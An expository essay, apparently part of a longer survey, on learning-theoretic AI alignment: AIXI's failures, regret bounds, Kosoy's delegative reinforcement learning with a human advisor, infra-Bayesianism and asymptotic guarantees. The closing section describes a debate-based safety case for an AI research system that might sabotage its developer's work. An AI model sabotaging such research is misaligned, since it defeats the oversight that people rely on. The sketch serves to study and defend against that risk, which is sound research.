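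Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, add a finite bound to an older limit result. Suppose some bits of a sequence are arbitrary and the rest follow a rule, such as every second bit repeating the one before. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's error on the predictable bits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of these errors can be infinite, but that the sum of their squares has a bound exponential in the length of the rule's program. The bound is only polynomial for rules that classify each bit from the bits before it and whose programs run within a fixed computable time limit.

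### Why acting breaks the guarantee

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program could simulate, again with weights of about 2^(−K). AIXI picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the weighted average of these environments, discounting later rewards. In the examples below, each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

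*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This is true by construction. This guarantee does not limit how badly AIXI can do in any one environment, including the one it is in.

Solomonoff's bound still applies to AIXI's predictions, but only for the actions it takes. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, the right lever always gives 1, and AIXI starts out expecting little from the right lever. If it only pulls the left lever, its predictions soon become almost perfect, and its total prediction error stays within the bound. It still loses half the available reward at every step, because no observation corrects its estimate for the right lever.

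Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do as well as possible in the long run, on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the proof relies on AIXI eventually ceasing to explore in some environments. An agent that explores gives up reward now, and discounting limits how much a discovery can be worth. Once the expected gain from exploring is below the expected loss, AIXI chooses safe actions, which produce no evidence that could change its estimate.

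### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better in the class of all deterministic environments that a program can simulate. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in this class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one tends to zero. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average of this gap over time tends to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

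They prove that no agent is strongly optimal in this class if the discounting is computable. With a discount of 99%, the argument goes like this:

1. In the first environment, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. Playing "down" 29 times in a row lowers the agent's value by more than 1/8. A strongly optimal agent can therefore do so only finitely often, and there is a step T after which it never does so again.
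2. The second environment is identical until step T. After that, the 29th "down" in a row pays 1, and so does every further "down".
3. The agent sees exactly the same rewards in both environments, so it never finds the jackpot. Its value stays at or below 1/2, while playing "down" from now on is worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75.

Weak optimality is possible with this kind of discounting, but no deterministic program achieves it. For any such program, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program chooses. With some other discounts, no agent achieves weak optimality, even an uncomputable one. For example, if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the agent looks further ahead as time passes, and it can't explore for long enough without losing too much reward.

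Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent keeps a list of all the environments and normally acts on the first one that fits its observations. With probability 1/k, it also starts a burst of random actions at step k that lasts about ln k steps. The agent takes only about 100 random actions in the first million steps. But the bursts never stop, and they get longer, so in the limit the agent discovers every mistake that matters.

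Suppose this agent is in the environment with the jackpot, the jackpot is available from the start, and the environment without it comes first on the list. The agent has to play "down" 29 times in a row by chance, which takes about a billion random actions. The number of random actions up to step n is about (ln n)²/2, so the agent should find the jackpot around a step number with 20,000 digits. The theorem holds for this agent, but nobody will ever see the benefit. Lattimore and Hutter themselves remark that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

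### A bad prior and an empty kind of optimality

For prediction, changing the universal machine adds a constant to the bound. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and a small number ε, say 0.01. Their construction then has four steps:

1. Let ξ be AIXI's original average over all environments. Define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays nothing, forever.
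2. Form a new average from half of ν and ε/2 of ξ. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so this is still a legitimate universal prior.
3. While the agent follows π, the two parts make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. The threat ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%.
4. Departing from π can therefore be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. If AIXI expects π to be worth more than 0.01, it follows π.

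Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 and the right one gives 1. AIXI's estimate for the left lever converges to 0.02, and unless it falls to 0.01 first, AIXI pulls the left lever forever. In a task where the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, the same construction can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

The same change of prior hardly affects prediction. Every source keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so Solomonoff's bound rises by at most ½·ln 200, or about 2.6. A predictor makes a few more errors before the data correct it, but an agent with the same prior can act in ways that mean it never sees the data that would correct it.

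A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a guarantee that seems independent of the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then there is a first situation on the way to that advantage in which the two choose different actions. Consider an environment that leads to this situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A program can simulate this environment even if no program can compute π, because it only has to contain that one situation and action. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

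Even if a prover had returned the 2002 theorem with a flawless proof, the theorem would not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because the policy "do nothing" also satisfies it. A useful test of any optimality theorem is whether an obviously terrible policy satisfies it too.

### What exploration recovers

The remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, studies a way to do this that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws an environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight. It follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward, then draws again. If each step's reward counts 99% as much as the previous step's, covering 99% of the discounted reward takes 459 steps.

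With the bad prior above, about one draw in a hundred gives an environment without the threat. If the best policy for that environment departs from π and the rewards continue when the agent follows it, the agent has permanently ruled out ν. AIXI never runs this test because it always acts on the average of all its hypotheses, which ν dominates.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. If the true environment belongs to a given countable class, the expected difference between the optimal value and the value Thompson sampling achieves tends to zero. Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's weak optimality result, this holds for any discounting.

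An agent can satisfy this and still ruin its prospects early on, because after falling into a trap it may be doing as well as is still possible. Leike and colleagues therefore add a recoverability assumption, which compares an agent that has followed the best policy all along with one that followed the worst policy for t steps and then switched to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected future value tends to zero as t grows. Under this assumption and mild conditions on the discounting, regret (the reward lost compared with the best-informed policy) grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

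The assumption is stricter than it looks. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, the agent always looks only a few hundred steps ahead, so recovery has to become faster and faster as time passes. Many ordinary environments don't satisfy this, even when no mistake in them is permanent. If the discount instead makes the agent look further ahead over time, the agent has longer to recover, and many more environments qualify.

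The theorem still gives no rate. A regret of m/ln(ln m) after m steps grows more slowly than m, so it satisfies the theorem's conclusion, yet after 10¹⁰⁰ steps the average loss would still be 18% of the maximum reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the first part of the agent's life, however long, is irrelevant to these results, so an optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy". They would prefer finite regret guarantees, but think these are likely impossible in such generality without further assumptions. They cite explicit rates for narrower classes of environments. For example, with K levers whose payoff distributions never change, the unavoidable worst-case regret after T steps is of order √(KT).

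More recent work has extended such guarantees to a wider range of agents but doesn't give a convergence rate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that doesn't model its environment. It predicts its own future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible, and their theorem specifies the settings needed. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, AIQI should act at random once in 10,000 steps, look 917 steps ahead and round its reward predictions to multiples of 1/10,000.

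Kim and Lee prove only that the waiting time exists. Their proof relies on the Blackwell and Dubins theorem, which Kosoy cited as a respectable result without rates. With the settings above and two possible actions, the proof starts to apply when the agent's probabilities for future events are accurate to about 10^(−1,682). A better proof might need far less accuracy, but this one can't support a claim about any realistic run.

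AIQI's hypothesis class must also contain the correct prediction of AIQI's own future rewards, which depend on its own predictions. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and a known mathematical device, the reflective oracle, makes it possible to meet. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a version of AIXI built on such an oracle has an "anytime" algorithm, which keeps improving its answer as it runs. This is a better result than any shown for AIXI itself, but it is also an asymptotic guarantee, because there is no computable point at which the algorithm's answer is good enough. Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, but their theorem is about the ideal version.

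### Explicit bounds with enormous constants

Hutter also defined an agent that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. In each cycle it runs all of them and, among those proven never to overestimate their own value, takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes AIXItl as superior to every other agent within the same limits, though it needs about t·2^l steps.

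This bound is finite, so we can calculate it for specific values. With a billion steps allowed per decision and programs of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, choosing a single action takes about 10³⁹ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 trillion years. For programs of 1,000 bits, the number of steps rises to about 10³¹⁰.

The same paper presents an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best method that provably works. It divides its computing time among three activities:

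- With 10% of the time, it goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
- With another 10%, it calculates these time limits for the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit.

If p is any program with such a proof, and t is its time limit on the given input, the algorithm finishes within

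5·t + d·s + c

steps, where s is the time needed to calculate t. A user who looks only at the first term sees a universal problem solver that is at most five times slower than the best. But d is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of p and of the program that calculates its time limit. And c is roughly 80·2^L·L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. If p has 1,000 bits and the program for the time limit has 100, d is about 5 × 10³³². A proof of 10,000 bits, about a page of text, makes c about 10³⁰²⁰. The factor of five describes the running time only for problems that would take even the best program longer than that.

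Hutter calls the constants tremendous and warns that the O() notation can be "severely misleading", since 10⁴² also counts as O(1). He hopes that better theorem provers could shrink the constants. This hope looks more reasonable now than in 2002, because c comes from trying every possible proof in order, whereas a modern prover may find a long proof in hours. Replacing the exhaustive search with a prover would lose the guarantee, since the prover might miss the proof. Running both side by side, with half of the proof-search time each, keeps the guarantee and at most doubles c. When the prover succeeds, the number of steps needed to find the proof falls from 10³⁰²⁰ to however many the prover used. The term with d stays unless the prover also finds a quick way to calculate the time limit.

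Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out another obstacle to a machine-checked proof that the algorithm works. The algorithm relies on every proof it finds, so proving that it always gives the right answer would also prove that its proof system is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. If the algorithm searches through Lean proofs, a conjecture given to a Lean prover has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, or something equally strong, because otherwise no proof exists.

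## Reading the regret bounds of learning-theoretic alignment

AIXI is optimal only on average over all computable environments. Kosoy's learning-theoretic research programme aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents in which the central theorems hold separately in every environment of a hypothesis class. These theorems are bounds on regret, the reward lost compared with the best-informed policy. A regret bound without unspecified constants is a finite bound, because a reader can calculate a limit on the loss from the number of steps and the size of the class.

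### Choosing among N predictors

The simplest example involves only prediction. In each round, N predictors give their forecasts, the learner follows one of them, and afterwards everyone sees how well each predictor did, as a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor. After T rounds, a standard bound on its expected value is

regret ≤ 2√(T ln N).

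The average regret per round is then at most 2√(ln N / T), which is no more than 0.01 once T ≥ 40,000 · ln N. For a million predictors that means about 550,000 rounds.

The bound holds for data from any source, even if all the predictors are bad. If one of the million were perfect, the learner could follow the majority of those that had made no mistake so far. Each of its mistakes would eliminate at least half of those remaining, so it would make at most 19. Without a perfect predictor, the bound allows the learner about 5,500 more mistakes than the best predictor over 550,000 rounds.

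An algorithm called Hedge achieves bounds of this kind:

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate.

To prove the bound, we track the total weight. It starts at N and can't end below the weight of the best predictor, which is e^(−ηL*) if that predictor's total loss is L*. In each round, the total shrinks at least by the factor exp(−η·(the learner's expected loss) + η²/2). If the learner's expected loss over all rounds is L, then N·exp(−ηL + η²T/2) ≥ exp(−ηL*). Taking logarithms gives

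L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) chooses the η that minimizes the right-hand side. This gives a bound of √(2T ln N) and shortens the wait for a million predictors to about 276,000 rounds. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) quotes a bound of √(T ln N) for a version whose learning rate falls over time, which halves that wait. It adds that no algorithm can beat the order of √(T ln N), so any further improvement must be in the constant.

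The random choice in step 2 is essential. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a blueprint for a body of learning theory, states the bound 2√(T ln N) for a learner that follows the weighted majority vote, which is false. In one counterexample, there are two predictors, one that always forecasts 0 and one that always forecasts 1, and every bit is the opposite of the learner's vote. After 100 rounds, the learner has made 100 mistakes and the better predictor at most 50, so the regret is at least 50, but the bound is only 16.7.

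If the predictors are instead all programs of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 of them, but ln N is only about 693,000, so 2.8 × 10¹⁰ rounds are enough. At a billion rounds a second, that takes 28 seconds. However, the bound doesn't include the computation each round requires, which is impossible for this class. Hedge keeps one weight in memory for every program, or about 10^301,030 weights, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

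### Tuning for a known horizon

The best learning rate depends on T, so the user has to know in advance how long the learner will run. For a million predictors and 276,000 rounds, the best rate is 0.01. If the learner keeps this rate for 100 times as long, the term ηT/2 alone adds 0.5% to the bound on average regret, whereas the best rate for the longer run would give a total bound of 0.1%. If the learner stops after 10,000 rounds, the bound is 14%, compared with 5% at the best rate for that length.

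This is easy to fix for prediction. The learner can guess a short horizon and, each time it reaches the end, restart with a horizon twice as long. This raises the bound by a factor of at most about 3.4. Decreasing the learning rate over time also works. Both methods work because poor tuning early on loses reward only during that early stretch.

### Traps

An agent's early mistake can eliminate all its later reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged. Action b moves the agent into a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In a second environment, a and b swap roles.

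The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so its probability q of choosing a as its first action is the same in both. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, so in that environment the agent expects to lose at least about half of all available reward, however long it runs. Its regret there is linear: it grows in proportion to time, so the average regret never shrinks.

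This rules out limit theorems as well as finite bounds. No agent's average regret tends to zero in every computable environment, because both of these environments are computable.

Most published regret bounds avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps, much like the recoverability assumption for Thompson sampling. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or compare the learner only with policies that start each episode from the learner's current state. Under that comparison, an agent that wrecks a spaceship in the first episode can have zero regret in all later ones, because no policy could do better from that state. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

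### Delegating to an advisor

To avoid traps, the agent needs outside knowledge. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, this comes from an advisor, who could be a human operator. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor and watches the action the advisor chooses.

The agent has N hypotheses, one of them true. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if it meets two conditions:

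- It never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run.
- In every state, it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the advisor may choose the best action only slightly more often than once in a hundred tries. An agent that always delegated would avoid every trap but could still have high regret. Kosoy's algorithm therefore uses the advisor mainly to find out what is safe:

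1. Start with equal belief in all N hypotheses.
2. At the start of each block of rounds, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plan to follow its best policy.
3. Before each action, check every hypothesis still in play. If the advisor would never take this action here according to any one of them, delegate. Otherwise, take the action.
4. After each round, update the beliefs by Bayes' rule and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

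The rule in step 3 works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action that the advisor might take is safe. As long as the true hypothesis is among those the agent is still considering, the agent never makes a fatal mistake on its own. The agent also learns from delegating, since it delegates when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. In the example with two actions, the agent delegates in the first round and sees the advisor take the safe action. It then discards the false hypothesis and never needs to delegate again.

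### What the delegation theorem gives at real sizes

Kosoy measures time by a discount factor γ, which corresponds to a horizon of about h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and measures regret as a share of the maximum reward. If h is long enough, then under every one of the N hypotheses

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / h]^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, and t is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward an ordinary, nonfatal mistake can lose. The theorem states the bound explicitly except for C, a universal constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. Because of the fourth root, halving the regret takes a horizon 16 times as long.

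Suppose C is 1. With 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, a regret of 0.01 needs a horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ rounds, or just over a year at a billion rounds a second. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon grows to 10²⁹ rounds, or about 3 trillion years at the same speed. If C were 10, both horizons would be 10,000 times longer.

The factor of N⁶ in the horizon is much larger than the ln N in the bound for predictors. Most of it comes from the last step of the proof. Kosoy first bounds the regret averaged over all N hypotheses, then bounds the worst case by N times the average. This factor of N in the regret becomes N⁴ in the horizon. If a bound on the average is enough, the N⁴ can be dropped, and the horizon for 1,000 hypotheses falls from 10²⁹ to about 10¹⁷ rounds. The remaining N² arises because the threshold η has to be well below 1/N, or the agent would discard the true hypothesis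 too often. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

A companion bound limits the number of delegations, which grows only with the fourth root of the horizon. In the example with 10 hypotheses, again with C = 1, the agent delegates at most about 600 million times with probability 98%. That is only one round in 56 million, but a human advisor who answered one request every second, day and night, would need 19 years to answer that many.

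An earlier version of the theorem shows how much the weak assumptions about the advisor increase regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) compares it with a previous result that required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. Total regret over n rounds is of order n^(2/3) under that stronger assumption and n^(3/4) with a merely sane advisor. If the hidden constants were 1, reaching an average regret of 0.01 would take a million rounds in the first case and 100 million in the second.

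The agent's settings depend on the horizon here too. When h is 10,000 times longer, η has to be about ten times smaller and the blocks ten times longer, because an agent with more future ahead of it has more to lose from a trap. Restarting with a doubled horizon doesn't help, because an agent tuned for a short horizon accepts some chance of a fatal mistake, and more careful settings later can't undo one. If that chance is 1%, the agent expects to lose about 1% of the reward it could have earned, however long it runs. The theorem therefore says that for every horizon there is an agent that works. A conjecture that one agent works for every horizon is a much stronger claim.

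### An objection about reachable states

On the AI Alignment Forum, where Kosoy posted the 2017 version, the user michaelcohen objected that it seems to cover only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That would be a serious flaw, since such environments have no traps. The user quoted the proof's assumption, made "without loss of generality", that all states are reachable from the initial one, and got no reply.

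But the line only removes states that the agent can never enter. These have no effect on regret, so the line doesn't have this consequence. In the two-action example, the agent can get from the start to the trap but not back. The environment therefore satisfies the assumption without being ergodic, and the theorem covers it.

In the same post, Kosoy names a more serious limitation, which is that the theorem assumes an advisor who never makes a catastrophic mistake. This is unrealistic, and it makes the theorem unsuitable for modelling an AI that is supposed to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor can already avoid them all. Kosoy later extended the setup to advisors with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Kosoy has also constructed a counterexample showing that a sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments.

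### When the true world is in no hypothesis

The delegation theorem also requires one of the N hypotheses to be exactly right, which is never the case for an agent in the physical world. Kosoy gives two reasons in an interview with the podcast AXRP. The world is far more complex than any model the agent can work with, and the agent can't have a perfect model even of itself, since it could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite.

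A good regret bound within the hypothesis class can be useless outside it. Suppose action X always gives reward 1, action Y always gives reward 0, and the agent also sees a 0 or a 1 after each action. Each of its hypotheses treats these bits as independent coin tosses whose bias may depend on the action. Consider a foolish policy that plays Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X forever after the first deviation. Coin tosses soon break the pattern, so under every hypothesis the policy plays Y fewer than 2.2 times on average. Its total expected regret therefore stays below 2.2, an excellent finite bound. But if the bits do alternate forever, the policy always plays Y and earns no reward.

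Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of a hypothesis that predicts every second bit in a sequence is 0 and makes no prediction about the others. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make every second bit 0. It can be exactly true even if no program could compute the remaining bits.

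Such a hypothesis determines only how much reward a policy gets in the worst case. The agent's regret is therefore the reward the best policy can guarantee under the hypothesis, minus the reward the agent actually gets. If several hypotheses are true, a regret bound for all of them limits how far the agent's reward can fall below the highest of their guarantees.

The foolish policy fails this test if the class includes the hypothesis that any sequence of bits is possible. Under this hypothesis, always playing X guarantees a reward of 1 per round, while the foolish policy gets nothing if the bits alternate.

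But a small change to the example brings the problem back. Suppose every 1 also costs the agent 10. If the bits can be anything, the worst case is an endless run of 1s, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 10 per round. On alternating bits, the foolish policy loses an average of 6 per round, 5 from the bits and 1 from playing Y. Because 6 is less than 10, the policy has no regret, even though playing X would have been better in every round. To exclude it, the class needs a more specific hypothesis, such as "every odd-numbered bit is 0". The guaranteed loss is then 5 per round, and the foolish policy exceeds it by 1. The agent's hypotheses don't have to describe the world fully, but they must account for most of the regularities that keep its losses below the worst case.

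Without such an explanation, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns could satisfy its regret bound and still touch the stove on a lucky day, because its total reward would remain above the guarantee. Kosoy accepts that the bound allows this, but thinks natural algorithms that satisfy it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. A rich enough class may always contain such a hypothesis, in which case exploration requires some touching. Kosoy has looked for a stricter criterion that would exclude the behaviour, but withdrew one proposal after finding that it made no sense. So these guarantees improve on the classical ones, which don't cover worlds outside the class, but they remain weak when the world offers more reward than the agent's hypotheses predict.

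### The bound for robust decision making

The most general result of this kind comes from Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over observations. Nature may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. For every true hypothesis, regret after T rounds is at most

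2T · d(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The decision-estimation coefficient, d(ε), measures how hard the class is. Some hypotheses fit the agent's current predictions for each action so closely that its actions would hardly reveal the difference. Roughly, d(ε) is the reward per round that the agent may have to give up because it can't tell such hypotheses apart, where ε sets how close the fit must be. The other terms describe the prediction method. With probability 1 − δ, its total error is at most β and its total overestimate of the reward is at most α.

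Controlling α takes extra work here. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that a lever pays at least 0.7, the lever always pays 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never contradicts the hypothesis, so it counts as accurate even though it is too optimistic every time.

Appel and Kosoy solve both problems with a prediction market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Every hypothesis is a bettor with some starting wealth. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the odds, its bettor would keep winning until it owned more than the total wealth, which is impossible. An additional, pessimistic bettor wins whenever the market overestimates the reward, so the market can't keep overestimating it for long either.

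As in Kosoy's limit on the winnings of a logical inductor's traders, the numbers come from the starting shares. The pessimist starts with half of the wealth, and the hypotheses divide the rest equally. For a class of M hypotheses, this gives

β ≤ ln(2M/δ) and α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

apart from a correction that can be made as small as one likes. Take a million hypotheses and δ = 0.001, and suppose that d(ε) = ε. Then β is about 21.4, and the average regret falls to 0.01 after about 3.3 million rounds. That is 12 times as long as the 276,000 rounds for a million predictors. In return, the agent can choose actions as well as make predictions, and its hypotheses can leave most of the world open.

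The theorem's weak point is the gap between this upper bound and the best known lower bound, which limits what any algorithm could achieve. The gap depends on how fast d(ε) shrinks. The waiting times below are for an average regret of 0.01, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| d(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | Wait by upper bound | Wait by lower bound |
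|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none | 10⁴ rounds | – |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 10⁸ rounds | 10⁴ rounds |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 10¹² rounds | 10⁸ rounds |

In the last two rows, the true waiting time could be anywhere within a factor of 10,000. The bounds are still tight enough to answer the asymptotic question of whether any algorithm has regret of order T^p with p < 1. Some algorithm does if d(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the prediction method's errors grow slowly enough. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm does.

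Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to tasks with S states and A actions, repeated in T episodes of H steps each, where nature can interfere at every step. Their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better for large T. If we adjust for a difference in assumptions and again ignore constants and logarithms, the earlier bound is better until T reaches about S⁷·A. That is 50 million episodes with 10 states and 5 actions, and 5 × 10¹⁴ with 100 states and 5 actions.

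The theorem doesn't cover traps, because each hypothesis assigns the same set of possibilities to every round, whatever the agent did before. Delegative reinforcement learning handles traps but assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses. A conjecture that combines the two has to include the assumptions each depends on.

### What is still missing

Appel and Kosoy point out that their algorithm for repeated tasks is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could have regret of order √T. Since then, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has described a working agent for problems with finitely many outcomes. In an environment with unknown and possibly hostile elements, this agent had better worst-case performance than an ordinary Bayesian agent. The research programme is still taking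 on people, and *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a January 2026 call for mentees.

The main obstacle is the richness of the hypothesis class, and one of Kosoy's examples shows that the difficulty isn't only computational. An agent sits at a terminal that accepts a 40-bit password, one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one earns a reward in every round from then on. There are no traps, and a program for this environment is only slightly longer than the password. But the agent has to try about 550 billion passwords on average, which takes some 22 trillion rounds. With 2⁴⁰ predictors, the bound at the start of this section requires only about a million rounds, because a learner that follows predictors sees how all of them would have done, while the agent at the terminal learns only that one password was wrong. So no regret bound for acting can grow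 slowly with the length of the environment's description, as Solomonoff's bound does for prediction. Kosoy has suggested a different definition of regret, which would treat the password as chance and not count it against the agent.

Kosoy hopes for a practical algorithm with a proved, or at least conjectured, infra-Bayesian regret bound for a sufficiently rich class. Even for ordinary Bayesian agents, Kosoy knows of such algorithms only for poor classes, such as environments with few states. Hardness results rule out such algorithms for some large classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time. Kosoy expects that some class in between is small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful, because that would be the simplest explanation of why deep learning solves so many different problems with fairly simple algorithms. But Kosoy can only speculate about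 what this class looks like.

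## Deciding whether an asymptotic guarantee is enough for the purpose

None of the theorems about logical induction, AIXI or regret gives usable numbers for a realistic AI system. How much this matters depends on what the theorem is for. A limit theorem is often enough to clear up a confusion about what is possible. It can support an argument that a trained system is safe, if other evidence connects the limit to the training run. It is rarely enough to rule out harm in a particular deployment.

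### Clearing up a confusion

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton had to contain a person. He was right, but he also thought that no machine could ever play chess, because the moves don't follow from one another like the steps of a calculation. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game and working backwards to find the best move. The search is finite, because a long enough stretch without a capture or a pawn move ends the game in a draw. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ continuations, and a machine checking 10¹⁸ a second would need some 10⁹⁴ years. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

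Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, uses this history to defend unbounded analysis, the study of what programs would do with unlimited computing power. Someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem, and faster hardware won't help, just as it wouldn't have helped Poe, who lacked the idea of a search tree. In Yudkowsky's view, alignment is at a similar stage, since nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI even on an impossibly large machine. AIXI was an important step because it was the first complete specification of an AI for such a machine, so researchers could point to exactly where its goals differ from what people want.

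A finite bound adds little here. We would learn no more about chess from Shannon's program if we knew exactly how many operations it takes. Someone looking for negative results is often better off giving a prover the asymptotic form of the hoped-for theorem, because refuting this weaker form also rules out every explicit bound that would imply it, whatever the constants. The two-action example with a trap is such a refutation for average regret.

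Yudkowsky admits that unbounded analysis has pitfalls. Nobody can run the programs, so some errors that a test would reveal go unnoticed. It is also easy to simplify away the confusing part of a problem. For example, the question of how an agent could trust a successor that it builds has a trivial answer if the agent can simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, and the interesting case is a successor more capable than the agent.

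Another mistake is to hide what we don't understand in a catch-all term. AIXI, for example, cannot represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head. Adding a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's hardware" would make the formula look complete, but nobody would know how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. The remedy is to state exactly what the paper left out and require the next attempt to include it. A proof that a prover returns within minutes deserves the same suspicion.

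### Supporting a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In 2025 the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) organized its research around safety cases. The team began with scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to judge unaided, and with the goal of making those systems honest (Hilton, 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*).

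The team's plan relied on asymptotic guarantees. These would be proofs that a training process yields a system meeting some specification, given good enough human data, enough training and a large enough network. Separate evidence, partly experimental, would then have to show that real training gets close to this limit. The team chose this compromise because experiments on current models may be too weak to establish that much more capable systems are safe, while full formal verification may be too hard to achieve.

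Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would look like for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The system learns through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
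2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below some ε.
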